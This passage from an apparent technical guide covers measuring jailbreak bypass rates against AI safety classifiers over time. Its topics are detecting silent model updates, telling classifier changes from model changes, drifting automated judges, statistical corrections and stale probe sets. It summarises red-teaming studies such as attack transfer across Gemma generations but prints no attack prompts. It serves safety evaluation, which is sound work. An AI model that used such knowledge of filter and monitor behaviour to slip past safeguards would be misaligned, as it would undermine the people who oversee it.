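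Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disputed that reading, arguing that a change in behaviour is different from a loss of capability. The June version of GPT-4 had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted such code as a failure to run even if the program was correct. The mathematics test asked only about prime numbers, so a model that switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime" would seem to lose an ability it may never have had. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, add that the study compared explicitly different versions, so it did not catch an unannounced change.

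Chauvin and colleagues' own method looks for unannounced changes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it first computes a probability for every possible next token. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records these numbers. They vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in varying batches, so the method averages each token's log-probability over two periods and measures how far apart the averages are. It then shuffles the replies between the periods many times to see how often chance produces a gap this large.

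In the laboratory, researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models. A randomly chosen test of an altered model scored higher than one of an unaltered model about 92% of the time, and the method could detect changes as small as one step of further training. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, hourly monitoring would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that rely on longer tests of the output.

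Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints but could not confirm them. Of the providers they contacted, two didn't reply and two declined to share details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. All but three of the suspected changes affected models with openly published weights. A team that rents its control model from a provider therefore can't assume the model is frozen, even if its weights are public.

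In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model using only the text of its replies. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. With randomness set to zero, a model should always choose its most probable token, but for some prompts two tokens are practically tied and tiny fluctuations decide between them. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, after which the model gives the same token every time. To find such prompts, they send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer.

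They used this method to monitor 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One matches an entry in provider Together AI's changelog, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. The other seven have no such direct confirmation. Their rule required the replies to stay on each side of a threshold for at least four days, so it would miss a change the provider reversed within a day or two.

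### Telling the model from the classifiers

A detected change may not affect the bypass rate. A provider may have moved the model to different hardware or stored its weights with less precision, and neither tracking method can distinguish these changes from retraining. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the token text changed but the probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial edit to the software that converts tokens into text. But infrastructure changes can be serious. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

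A developer can also change a separate classifier without affecting the model's probabilities. The letter "x" passes both a strict classifier and a lax one, and the model computes the same next token either way. The new classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 could therefore have gone live without either tracking method detecting it. Changes to the model's hidden instructions are easier to detect, because those instructions come before the "x" in the model's input.

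To detect a classifier change, the team has to record whether a classifier blocked each failed probe or the model refused it. Suppose the classifiers block 450 of the 500 probes in the reference week. For the other 50, the user sees the model's own response, and 10 of these responses are bypasses. If the classifiers block only 400 probes in the new week and 20 of the other 100 succeed, the success rate among unblocked probes is still 20%, which points to looser classifiers. If the classifiers still block 450 but 20 of the other 50 succeed, that rate has risen to 40%, and the model's refusals have probably weakened.

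The share of unblocked probes that the model refuses can mislead when the classifiers change, because the newly unblocked probes may be easier or harder for the model to refuse. Comparing only the probes that got past the classifiers in both weeks is safer. A tester with a second account that has no live classifiers can also measure the model alone. If a provider shows the same message for blocks and refusals, an outside tester with an ordinary account may be unable to tell them apart.

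Together, these measurements suggest where to look first:

| Target's bypass rate, relative to the control | Model's token probabilities | Share of probes that classifiers block | Where to look first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | Shift | Steady | The model, its hidden instructions or the hardware |
| Rises | Steady | Falls | The classifiers |
| Rises | Steady | Steady | Chance, the team's account, or a change that the short prompts missed |
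| Steady | Shift | Steady | A change that doesn't affect these probes |

These clues are only starting points, because two changes can happen in the same week. The strongest evidence comes from reversing the suspected change. If the developer restores the old classifier for a test account and the bypass rate drops from 4% back to 2% over enough probes, the new classifier probably caused the increase.

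### The date in the hidden instructions

A test's prompts can also change without anyone editing them. Many open models come with a chat template, code that formats each conversation for the model, and some templates insert today's date into the hidden instructions. Zahran and colleagues changed only this date in six models. A median of 6.6% of benchmark questions switched between right and wrong when the date changed from one plausible date to another between 2024 and 2026. Most of the switches cancelled out, so the typical score moved by only 2.3 points. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3% of questions, about as many as changing the number of requests that the server processes together.

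They also reran 786 bypasses from six attack families that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, when the date was set to 26 April 2026. With the same date, all 786 worked again. With each of eight other plausible dates, between 68% and 85% still worked. More than half failed on at least one of the eight dates, but only 2.5% failed on all of them. The effect also varied by attack family. Across the dates, the share that still worked ranged from 58% to 93% in one family and from 81% to 93% in another.

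A new date doesn't necessarily lower the overall bypass rate. The experiment included only the 786 attempts that had succeeded on the original date, so it could not detect failed attempts that might have worked on another date. In the weekly example, a new date might block two or three of the 10 bypasses and let through two or three of the other 490 probes, leaving the total at 10. But a team that builds its probe set entirely from last month's successful attacks will probably see a drop on the first rerun, and may wrongly attribute it to a filter update.

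The date can affect a filter too. Zahran and colleagues trained detectors to recognise harmful prompts from the internal activity of the same small model. With a fixed threshold, the detectors missed 2.4% of harmful prompts on the original date and 3.7–4.4% on the plausible dates that changed the model's output most.

A control model doesn't remove this effect, because the date affects each model differently. If the team fixes the control's date while the provider inserts today's date for the target, only the target's date changes. For models it runs itself, the team should set the date explicitly and keep the template, batch size, numerical precision and software versions fixed. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used evaluation tools and leaderboards and found that none fixes the date by default.

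Outside testers can't control a date that a provider adds on its own servers, but they can log the time of every request. Spreading the 500 probes over the week also keeps one unusual date from affecting the whole count. For models that the team runs itself, the log should include the full text the model received, with the date filled in. Results under one fixed date may not hold under others, so it is worth occasionally repeating a sample of probes under several dates.

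### A comparison across eight releases

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) used a fixed probe set but no frozen control. Twenty-six experienced testers wrote 726 prompts that tried to draw out harmful answers, half as text and half as matching versions with an image. Ford and colleagues sent the same prompts to four models and later to those models' successors. People rated each answer from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), producing 82,256 ratings.

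The published bypass rate is roughly the share of ratings above 1. The last column of this table comes from the same ratings but counts only those of 3 (moderately harmful) or higher:

| Models | Published bypass rate | Ratings of moderate harm or worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 15.2% → 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5.7% → 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 53.4% → 43.4% |
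| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 30.9% → 26.9% |

These published rates come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives lower first-phase rates for some models, including 4–7% for GPT-4o, but only the appendix rates match the changes the paper reports.

The prompts stayed the same, so they can't explain the changes, but the raters were different. Seventeen people rated the first phase and 12 rated the second, probably with no overlap, since the analysis of refusals lists 29 participants. If the new raters were quicker to call an answer mildly harmful, every newer model would look worse. Ford and colleagues didn't rerun the older models in the second phase, and the study has no other control that would reveal this problem.

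The families can still serve as rough controls for one another. GPT's bypass rate rose by 8 points while Pixtral's fell by 7, and a shift in the raters' standards that affected all models equally can't explain that 15-point difference. At least one of the two families probably changed, but these data aren't enough to tell which one. If the new raters were lenient enough to lower every model's rate by 7 points, Pixtral didn't change and GPT became 15 points worse. If they were strict enough to raise every rate by 8 points, GPT didn't change and Pixtral improved by 15.

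The raters' standards may also have affected the families differently. Raters labeled GPT-4o's response a stock refusal in 63% of ratings, compared with only 0.4% for GPT-5. A strict rater can find more to object to in a longer answer that engages with the request than in a short refusal. This may be why GPT's rise comes entirely from answers that raters called mildly harmful, while the share with moderate or worse harm fell. For Claude, both measures rose, which makes a real increase somewhat more plausible.

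Rerunning the four older models in the second phase would have shown how much of each change came from the test. If some were no longer available, the new raters could have scored a sample of those models' stored answers to measure at least the difference between the two groups of raters.

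## Did the judge that scores the answers change?

The doubt about Ford and colleagues' two groups of raters applies to automated judges too. Such a judge usually consists of a language model, written instructions and a threshold, and changing any of them can change the bypass rate. The model is often the least stable part, because teams rent it from a provider that may update it without notice. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judging methods, five of which rely on a language model. It uses the same model for all five, because a method's performance can vary with the model.

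In version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, attacks raised the share of unsafe answers by 19.8 percentage points. In version 1.0, they raised it by only 7.6 points. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, warn that this drop is not direct evidence of safer models, because the judge changed along with the models, the prompts and the attacks.

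### Why false positives matter most

As before, the expected measured rate combines the true bypass rate $\alpha$ with the share of real bypasses that the judge catches (TPR) and the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags (FPR):

$$\text{measured rate}=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Take a true rate of 2% and a judge that catches 90% of real bypasses. The table shows what happens in an average week of 500 probes if an update raises the judge's false-positive rate from 0.5% to 2.5%:

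| | FPR of 0.5% | FPR of 2.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real bypasses flagged (of 10) | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless answers flagged (of 490) | 2.5 | 12.3 |
| Measured bypass rate | 2.3% | 4.25% |

The measured rate nearly doubles although the filters let through exactly as much as before.

At a true bypass rate of 2%, one extra percentage point of FPR adds 0.98 points to the measured rate, while one extra point of TPR adds only 0.02. Better detection of real bypasses therefore can't explain the alarm. Even if the judge went from catching 90% of them to all of them, the measured rate would rise only from 2.3% to 2.5%.

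This is hard to see from overall accuracy. In the example, the update lowers the judge's accuracy only from 99.3% to 97.4%, but the share of its flags that are real bypasses falls from about 79% to 42%.

A real judge can have error rates in this range. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) checked an automated judge against human labels for 600 jailbreak attempts on four commercial models. The judge's three parts score whether an answer complies, addresses the attacker's goal and contains the harmful details on a prepared list. It flags an answer only if all three scores are high enough. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the real bypasses. At those error rates, a true bypass rate of 2% would be measured as about 3.8%.

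The judge's error rate also varied by subject. It wrongly flagged 7.6% of failed attempts on chemical weapons, but less than 3% in each of the other four areas. If a team used this judge and sent more chemistry probes one week, the measured bypass rate could rise even if neither the filters nor the judge had changed.

### Correcting the measured rate

If the team knows both error rates, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

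$$\alpha=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to correct estimates from imperfect tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. In the example after the update, it gives (4.25 − 2.5)/(90 − 2.5) = 2%, which is the true rate.

The correction works only with the current judge's error rates. If the team doesn't know about the update and still uses an FPR of 0.5%, the corrected rate is 4.2%. The team would then wrongly rule out the judge, which was the only cause.

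The error rates are also estimates, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take into account. They estimate TPR and FPR from a calibration set, a collection of answers that both people and the judge have scored. For a measured rate $p$ from $n$ answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\alpha)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}+\alpha^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

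where $m_0$ is the number of harmless answers in the calibration set and $m_1$ the number of real bypasses. The first term is the ordinary noise in the weekly count. The other two come from the uncertainty in the judge's error rates, and the denominator magnifies all three when the judge is poor.

For the week with 17 flags, the 95% interval runs from 1.99% to 5.4%. If the team knows for certain that the FPR is 0.5% and the TPR is 90%, the correction moves this interval to 1.7–5.5%. But if the 0.5% comes from a calibration set in which the judge flagged one of 200 harmless answers, that result is compatible with any FPR from 0.01% to about 2.8%. Combining the extremes of both intervals then gives a cautious range of 0% to 6% for the true bypass rate, which is too wide to be useful. If the judge had flagged 10 of 2,000 harmless answers, the range would be 1.2–5.7%.

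Most of the human labels should therefore go to harmless answers. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed budget, which for the judge in the example gives nearly ten labelled harmless answers for every labelled bypass.

Having people score a random sample of answers directly may be better than correcting the judge. Lee and colleagues give a condition under which the corrected judge is the better choice, assuming it can score an unlimited number of answers. At a true bypass rate of 2%, a judge with an FPR of 0.5% meets the condition, but one with an FPR of 2.5% does not. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they examined met it.

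This correction works even if the calibration set contains a much larger share of bypasses than the weekly answers do. Lee and colleagues show that several alternative corrections become biased in that case. Theirs requires only that the judge's error rates, measured separately for real bypasses and for non-bypasses, are the same on the new answers as on the calibration set.

That condition can fail badly. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on exam questions and corrected both scores with error rates measured on only one of them. In one subject, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A team runs the same risk when it applies error rates measured before a model update to answers written after it.

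Fiedler recommends checking whether TPR minus FPR, a measure of judge quality known as Youden's $J$, is high and similar for both models. This check is sensible for exam scores but too coarse for rare bypasses. In the example, $J$ falls only from 0.895 to 0.875 while the measured bypass rate nearly doubles. A team monitoring rare events should track the FPR itself.

### Rescoring a labelled reference set

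*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell during monitoring whether the judge or the system being scored has changed. The method adds a second test to the one that already tracks the system's scores.

Before monitoring begins, the team collects a labelled reference set, which is a fixed set of human-scored answers. The judge scores every answer in it, and the team records the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores. This first gap is the baseline, so the judge's scores don't have to match the human ones.

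During monitoring, the current judge regularly rescores a randomly chosen answer from the set. In Li's main configuration, the set has 200 answers and the judge rescores one for every five new items in the live stream. If $y$ is the judge's score and $h$ the human score, both between 0 and 1, the gap on a scale from 0 to 1 is

$$g=\frac{y-h+1}{2}$$

A second e-process, which is a running bet against "no change", then multiplies its wealth by

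$$1\pm\lambda\,(g_0-g)$$

where $g_0$ is the baseline gap and $\lambda$ a stake that depends only on earlier results. With the plus sign, the bet wins on average if the judge has become harsher, and with the minus sign if it has become more lenient. Li runs both for each of five aspects of quality, which makes ten bets. An alarm at 100 units of wealth limits the total chance of a false alarm to 10%.

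The answers and human scores in the reference set never change, so a change in the monitored system can't affect this test. The test of the live scores is ambiguous, because either a worse system or a harsher judge can set it off. Li combines the two in a rule with three possible verdicts:

- "None" means that neither test has raised an alarm.
- "Judge" means that the reference test has raised an alarm, either on its own or no later than $W$ items after the live test.
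- "System" means that the live test has raised an alarm and the reference test has not done so within $W$ items.

A changed judge affects both tests, and the live test may react first. Without the waiting window $W$, the team would then blame the system before the reference test had enough evidence. A longer window delays a "system" verdict, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee that a change in the system alone leads to a "judge" verdict at most 10% of the time.

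If both tests raise an alarm within the window, the verdict is "judge" even if the system has also changed. Li reasons that live scores from a changed judge are not reliable evidence about the system. The team has to recalibrate the judge before it can rule out a second change.

### How well the rule worked

Li tested the rule on a public collection of chatbot answers with human quality ratings. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change occurred at item 300. Li ran each condition 60 times.

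In one experiment, Li replaced the judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash to imitate an unannounced version change. The new judge was slightly more lenient, with average scores at most 0.07 higher. The reference test detected the change in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 items, and the rule never attributed the change to the system. But the live test checked only for falling scores, so a more lenient judge could hardly have triggered it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect a small change in the judge, but provides little evidence about whether it can tell a change in the judge from a change in the system.

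A second experiment kept the same judge model but told it to score more strictly, which lowered most of its average scores by between 0.04 and 0.15. This change could make the live test raise a misleading alarm. The rule correctly gave the verdict "judge" in 110 of 120 runs with a window of 300 items, but in only 91 with a window of 50. Li counts that verdict as correct even in the half of the runs where the system had also got worse.

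The rule depends heavily on how often the judge rescores reference answers. When Li used only 50 reference answers and rescored one for every 20 new items, the test detected the version change in 4 of 60 runs. When an artificial shift made the judge much harsher, the live test usually signaled a change long before the reference test did. With this shift and a window of 50, the rule attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs, although only the judge had changed.

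Li also ran two older methods on the reference scores. One was a z-test on a rolling window, which Li describes as common industry practice. It repeats an ordinary 5% significance test after every new score. The other was the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, with its threshold set using 60 streams that contained no change.

| Method | False alarms in unchanged streams | Version change caught | Stricter prompt caught |
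| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li's e-process | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% |

These detection rates appear to exclude runs in which the alarm came before the change, which would explain why the e-process's rate is 97% here but was 60 out of 60 in the earlier experiment. The z-test raised an early alarm in 16 of 60 runs. Page–Hinkley had few false alarms, but it detected the version change no more often than it raised an alarm when nothing had changed.

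Li repeated the experiments on summaries of Reddit posts without retuning anything. The rule detected the version change in 50 of 60 runs. It correctly assigned every run with the stricter prompt at the 300-item window, probably because the prompt lowered scores more on summaries.

This single-author preprint covers only the quality of ordinary answers. Li did not test the method on bypasses, where scores are usually yes or no and nearly all are no.

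### Using a reference set for bypasses

The same reasoning applies to a bypass judge, but the reference set needs a different mix of answers. Li's gap is an average over the whole set, so opposite errors can cancel. If an updated judge flags five more harmless answers and misses five more real bypasses, the average gap stays the same. But at a true bypass rate of 2%, the new false positives would change the weekly count far more than the new misses. A team should therefore test the harmless and harmful reference answers separately and include more harmless ones.

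Weekly probing also makes the waiting window largely unnecessary. Rescoring requires only calls to the judge, so the team can run the whole reference set just before it scores the week's answers. Suppose the set has 400 harmless answers, of which the judge used to flag two. This week it flags the same two and eight more. By McNemar's test, if the judge hadn't changed, there would be a 0.4% chance that all eight changed verdicts would be new flags. The team then knows it shouldn't compare this week's count with the old baseline.

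The team can also have the current judge rescore the 500 stored answers from a baseline week. The old judge flagged 10 of these. If the current judge flags 17, the change in the judge is enough to explain the alarm. If it also flags 10, the cause probably lies in the new answers, though that doesn't prove that the filters have weakened.

### When an unchanged judge makes more mistakes

A judge can become less accurate without changing, because its error rates depend on the answers it receives. Suppose 100 of the 500 probes now come from a new attack family whose answers have an unfamiliar form. The true bypass rate is still 2% in every family, but the judge wrongly flags 6% of the new family's harmless answers and 0.5% of the others. On average, the judge will then flag about 17 answers, of which nine are real bypasses and eight are false positives. The reference set contains no answers of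 the new kind, so its scores stay the same. If the live test raises an alarm, Li's rule will return "system".

Such a gap arose in the MLCommons benchmark. Maple and colleagues calibrated their judge on 859 human-labeled answers to ten attacks. They added two more attacks to the benchmark after fixing this set, so it contains no answers to either. During validation, they also found that the judge couldn't properly handle one of the twelve attacks, and they left that attack out of the results.

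Judges can err in both directions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful text reversed the verdict of every language-model judge in at least 57% of cases. Such answers would make a bypass rate look too low. An audit in *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that on the 20 prompts hardest to break, almost all of the successes one judge reported were false. On such prompts, the judge's errors keep the measured rate above zero, however strong the filters are.

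A new model version can have the same effect as a new attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two different judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful answer, an error they rarely made with other models. If an update causes a deployed model to give safe responses that the judge misreads in this way, the measured bypass rate will rise and the filters will seem to be at fault.

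Human labels can also go out of date. Li notes that if the labeling standard changes, the reference test no longer shows clearly whether the judge has drifted. The standard for what counts as a bypass could change when a provider revises its usage policy.

### Fresh human labels on current answers

People have to label some of this week's answers to find out how the judge performs on them. The quickest step is to read everything the judge flagged, which in the example is only 17 answers. If eight are false positives, nine real bypasses remain. The team should compare the nine with the number of confirmed bypasses in earlier weeks, not with the old count of flags, because some of those flags were probably false too.

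Reading only the flagged answers can't reveal bypasses that the judge missed. The judge that Timm and colleagues tested missed nearly a quarter of them. A new attack style that the judge often misses could double the true bypass rate while the number of confirmed bypasses stays the same, so people also need to read a random sample of the answers that the judge marked harmless.

That sample has to be fairly large. If 12 of the 483 answers the judge passed in the example were really bypasses, a random sample of 100 would miss all 12 about 6% of the time. Each bypass found in the sample represents about five in the whole group. If reviewers confirm nine of the flagged answers and find one bypass among the 100 sampled, the best estimate for the week is about 14 bypasses, or 2.8%, with a wide margin of error. The team can improve the estimate by sampling more heavily from new attack families,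 where it expects the judge to make more mistakes, as long as it records each answer's chance of selection.

The team must take those chances into account when it calculates error rates. Suppose reviewers read all 17 flagged answers and find eight false positives, then read 100 of the unflagged answers and find that all are harmless. The judge wrongly flagged 8 of the 108 harmless answers they read, an apparent FPR of 7.4%. But each of the 100 represents nearly five answers that the judge correctly passed, so the real FPR is about 1.6%. Using 7.4% in the Rogan–Gladen formula would make the corrected bypass rate negative.

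Timm and colleagues based their sampling on how often each model failed. For two models with many bypasses, they drew 400 answers, half flagged by the judge and half not. For two models that rarely failed, they drew 100 answers each at random. In a weekly run with a bypass rate near 2%, a random sample of 100 would contain only about two real bypasses. That sample could show whether the judge flags too many harmless answers, but it would provide very little evidence about how many bypasses the judge misses.

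Human reviewers disagree too. In the MLCommons project, nine people independently labelled 40 answers, and the reliability of their final verdicts was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. A single reviewer then labelled each of the remaining 819. Timm and colleagues had two people label a fifth of their sample, and later re-examined every case in which the judge and the human label differed. Re-examining only the disagreements corrects some human mistakes, but it also favours the judge, because errors that the judge and the human share remain uncorrected.

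It is safer to re-examine a random share of the agreements as well, and to hide the judge's verdict from the reviewers. The team can also mix some old reference answers into each new batch without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If the reviewers now label more of the old answers as bypasses than they did before, their own standard has shifted.

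## What happens to the comparison when the probe set is revised?

Weekly counts are easiest to compare while the probes stay the same. But when a probe gets through, engineers can use it to train the next classifier, so the set gradually turns into a list of attacks the filters have been trained to catch. New probes solve this problem but have no baseline. If the team replaces its 500 old probes with 500 new ones and the count goes from 10 to 17, the filters may have weakened, or the new probes may be better at getting through.

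Developers have both reused old probe sets and introduced new ones. For Grok 4.20, xAI reused the refusal test from its Grok 4 model card, a set of several thousand prohibited requests in six languages (*Grok 4.20 Model Card*, 2026). OpenAI introduced a harder test of prohibited content because its models had come close to the top score on the old one (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026).

### How a fixed set goes stale

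Suppose a developer trains a classifier on all 500 probes and the weekly count of bypasses drops from 10 to 2. The classifier may have learned to recognise the techniques, or only these particular prompts. To find out, the developer can write 500 new probes with the same mix of attack families and types of harm but different requests and wording. If these also produce about 2 bypasses, the protection extends beyond the old set. If they produce 10, the old set probably no longer reflects the bypass rate on new prompts. If the two sets had the same underlying bypass rate, the old set would produce this many fewer bypasses by chance only about 2% of the time.

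A stale set also hides later changes. If the filters weaken and the bypass rate on fresh probes doubles from 2% to 4%, the number of successful bypasses on the stale set might go from 2 to 4, which is easy to miss.

Keeping a probe set secret helps it stay useful for longer. Maple and colleagues withhold their attack prompts, partly so that developers can't tune their models to the benchmark. But an outside tester who probes a deployed model through its normal interface sends every prompt to the developer's servers, so even a secret set is useful only for a limited time.

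### Old attacks on new Gemma models

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, measured how well attacks developed against one model work on others, using four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, released between 2024 and 2026. An automated search developed attacks against each model separately. It kept the highest-scoring attack for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm, and ran three times per model with different random seeds. Mitra then replayed each collection of attacks on the other three generations. A small language model judged every answer, and an attack counted as a success only if the answer was both harmful and not a refusal.

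| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks developed against this model | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| The same attacks, counting every non-refusal | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| 400 plain requests without any attack | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

When Mitra replayed attacks on a different model generation from the one they were developed against, only 1.4–7.9% succeeded. Attacks developed against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4. A team that had kept these attacks as its fixed probe set would have reported a 93% fall in the bypass rate. A fresh search against Gemma 4 found attacks that succeeded 12.3% of the time, a 64% fall from the Gemma 3 rate.

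Attacks from the other three generations succeeded on Gemma 3 only 4.5–6.7% of the time, even though it was the easiest model to attack, so better filters don't explain all of the low transfer. The search seems to find weaknesses specific to each model, which makes its attacks lose most of their effectiveness on any other model, whether stronger or weaker.

The study's 400 plain requests are a static set, and their success rate more than doubled from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. This suggests that static benchmarks can detect the rise at Gemma 3, although Mitra argues that they would miss it altogether. The plain requests did not show how much harder Gemma 4 was to attack than Gemma 1, since both had rates near 5%.

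The rates for each generation are tentative. Every Gemma 3 run had a higher rate than every Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 run, but three runs per model are too few to establish significance at the usual 5% level. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and two of them separate the groups completely, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 10%. The models also range in size from 7 to 31 billion parameters.

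The first version of the paper counted every non-refusal as a success, including many answers that contained nothing harmful. This overstated harmful successes by a factor of 2 to 3 on the model that the search had targeted, and by a factor of 6 to 16 on the other generations. The stricter criterion is also imperfect, since a larger judge confirmed only 34 of the 46 answers that the small judge had called harmful.

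### Probes chosen because they worked

Teams often build a new set from attacks that recently succeeded. This produces a selection error called regression to the mean. Suppose 1,000 probes each have a 10% chance of success. In one run about 100 succeed, and the team keeps those 100 as its new set. On the next run, each still has a 10% chance, so about 10 succeed. The set's bypass rate appears to have fallen from 100% to about 10%, although the system hasn't changed.

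The size of the fall depends on how much the probes differ. If $\bar p$ is the average chance of success in the original pool and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of that chance between probes, the expected success rate of the selected probes on a rerun is

$$\bar p+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p}$$

If all 1,000 probes have the same 10% chance of success, the variance between them is zero and the success rate of the 100 selected probes returns to 10% on a rerun. If 50 probes always succeed and the other 950 succeed about 5% of the time, the average is still 10%, but about 53 of the 100 selected probes succeed again. If 100 probes always succeed and the rest never do, all 100 succeed again. Zahran and colleagues saw a milder drop of the same kind when they replayed successful attacks under other dates.

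Replacing failed probes with newly successful ones raises the measured bypass rate even when the filters have not changed. Suppose each of the 500 probes in the weekly set has a 2% chance of success, so a run should produce about 10 bypasses. The team replaces 100 probes that failed with 100 attacks that have just worked, which it found by trying many candidates with a 9% chance of success each. If it counts the trial results as part of this week's run, the total is about 108 bypasses, or 21.6%. If it reruns the whole revised set, it should expect 17 bypasses, 8 from the 400 old probes and 9 from the 100 new ones.

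The fall from 108 to 17 is entirely selection error, and the team avoids it by discarding the run it used to choose the probes. But the rise from 10 to 17 will persist on every later run, because the revised set is harder for the filters. A second refresh of 100 original probes would raise the expected count to about 24. A team that refreshes its probes this way every month will see the bypass rate climb steadily even if the system doesn't change.

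### Running both sets on the same system

The most direct way to link the old and new probe sets is to send both to the same system in the same week, with the same settings and judge. Suppose the old set produces 10 bypasses and the new one produces 20. If the new set produces 17 a week later, that is a slight fall from its own baseline of 20, though it would look like a rise against the old set's 10.

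To continue the old series, the team needs a link factor, which here is 20/10 = 2. One week of overlap gives a poor estimate of it. If the results are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.2, so 17 bypasses on the new set could equal anywhere from 4 to 18 on the old one, before allowing for the noise in the 17. Four weeks of overlap at the same rates would narrow the factor to between 1.4 and 2.9, or 6 to 12 bypasses on the old set.

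A developer that has kept the old version of its system can do the overlap run later by sending the new probes to that version. Outside testers usually can't, but they can run both sets on a frozen control model. They then have to assume that the new probes are harder to resist by the same factor for the control and the target. The Gemma results make that assumption look doubtful, at least for attacks developed against one model.

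In the MLCommons benchmark, the measured effect of attacks fell from 19.8 points to 7.6 between releases, and the change is hard to explain without an overlap between them. Maple and colleagues report that the three smaller systems in the new release averaged about 21 points, close to the old figure, while three of the five large systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The choice of systems may therefore account for much of the fall, but the published averages aren't enough to separate its effect from those of the changes in the prompts, attacks and judge.

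The benchmark also grades each system by dividing its rate of unsafe answers by that of a reference system. This partly corrects for the difficulty of the prompts within one release. Grades can be compared across releases only if the reference system stays the same, but it can change when the panel of systems changes, because the reference is the second-best of the smaller systems on unmodified prompts.

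### Keeping some probes and reweighting the rest

A team can link the two sets with less work by keeping some of the old probes in the new set. These are called common probes. Suppose the team keeps 200 of its 500 probes and replaces the other 300. The common probes produce 4 bypasses both before and after the revision, while the 300 discarded probes produced 6 and their replacements produce 13. The total rises from 10 to 17, but the common probes provide no evidence that the filters have changed.

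The 200 probes don't prove it either, because they are too few to detect a doubled bypass rate reliably. An alarm set at 9 or more bypasses has a false-alarm risk of about 2% a week and would catch a doubling only 41% of the time. With all 500 probes, an alarm set at 17 or more would catch it 78% of the time at a similar false-alarm risk.

The team should randomly choose which probes to keep from one version to the next. Keeping only those that worked last month will lower their bypass rate on the next run through selection error, and keeping only those that failed will raise it. The shared probes also go stale first because they stay in use longest. One solution is to replace a random fifth of the set every few months, so that consecutive versions always share 80% of their probes and each probe stays in use for a limited time on average.

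A revision that changes only the proportions of the categories needs just arithmetic. The team calculates the bypass rate in each category and averages these rates with fixed weights:

$$\text{adjusted rate}=\sum_c w_c\,r_c$$

Here $r_c$ is the current rate in category $c$, and $w_c$ is the category's share of the original set. In the earlier example, one attack family succeeds 11% of the time and everything else succeeds 1% of the time. When the stronger family grew from 50 probes to 120, the expected number of successes rose from 10 to 17. With the original weights of 10% and 90%, the adjusted rate stays at 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%.

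Reweighting can't correct for harder prompts within a category, or for a category that appears in only one of the probe sets. Reorganising the categories also complicates the comparison. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, for example, OpenAI merges its harassment test into its hate test. A team with the result of every prompt could rebuild the old categories, but the published scores alone aren't enough.

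### Chaining several sets

Over several years a team may go through many sets. Statistical offices have the same problem with consumer prices, because the goods in the shopping basket change. They calculate the change within each basket, and multiply the changes together. The same method works for bypass rates if neighbouring sets overlap:

| | Set A | Set B | Chained index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
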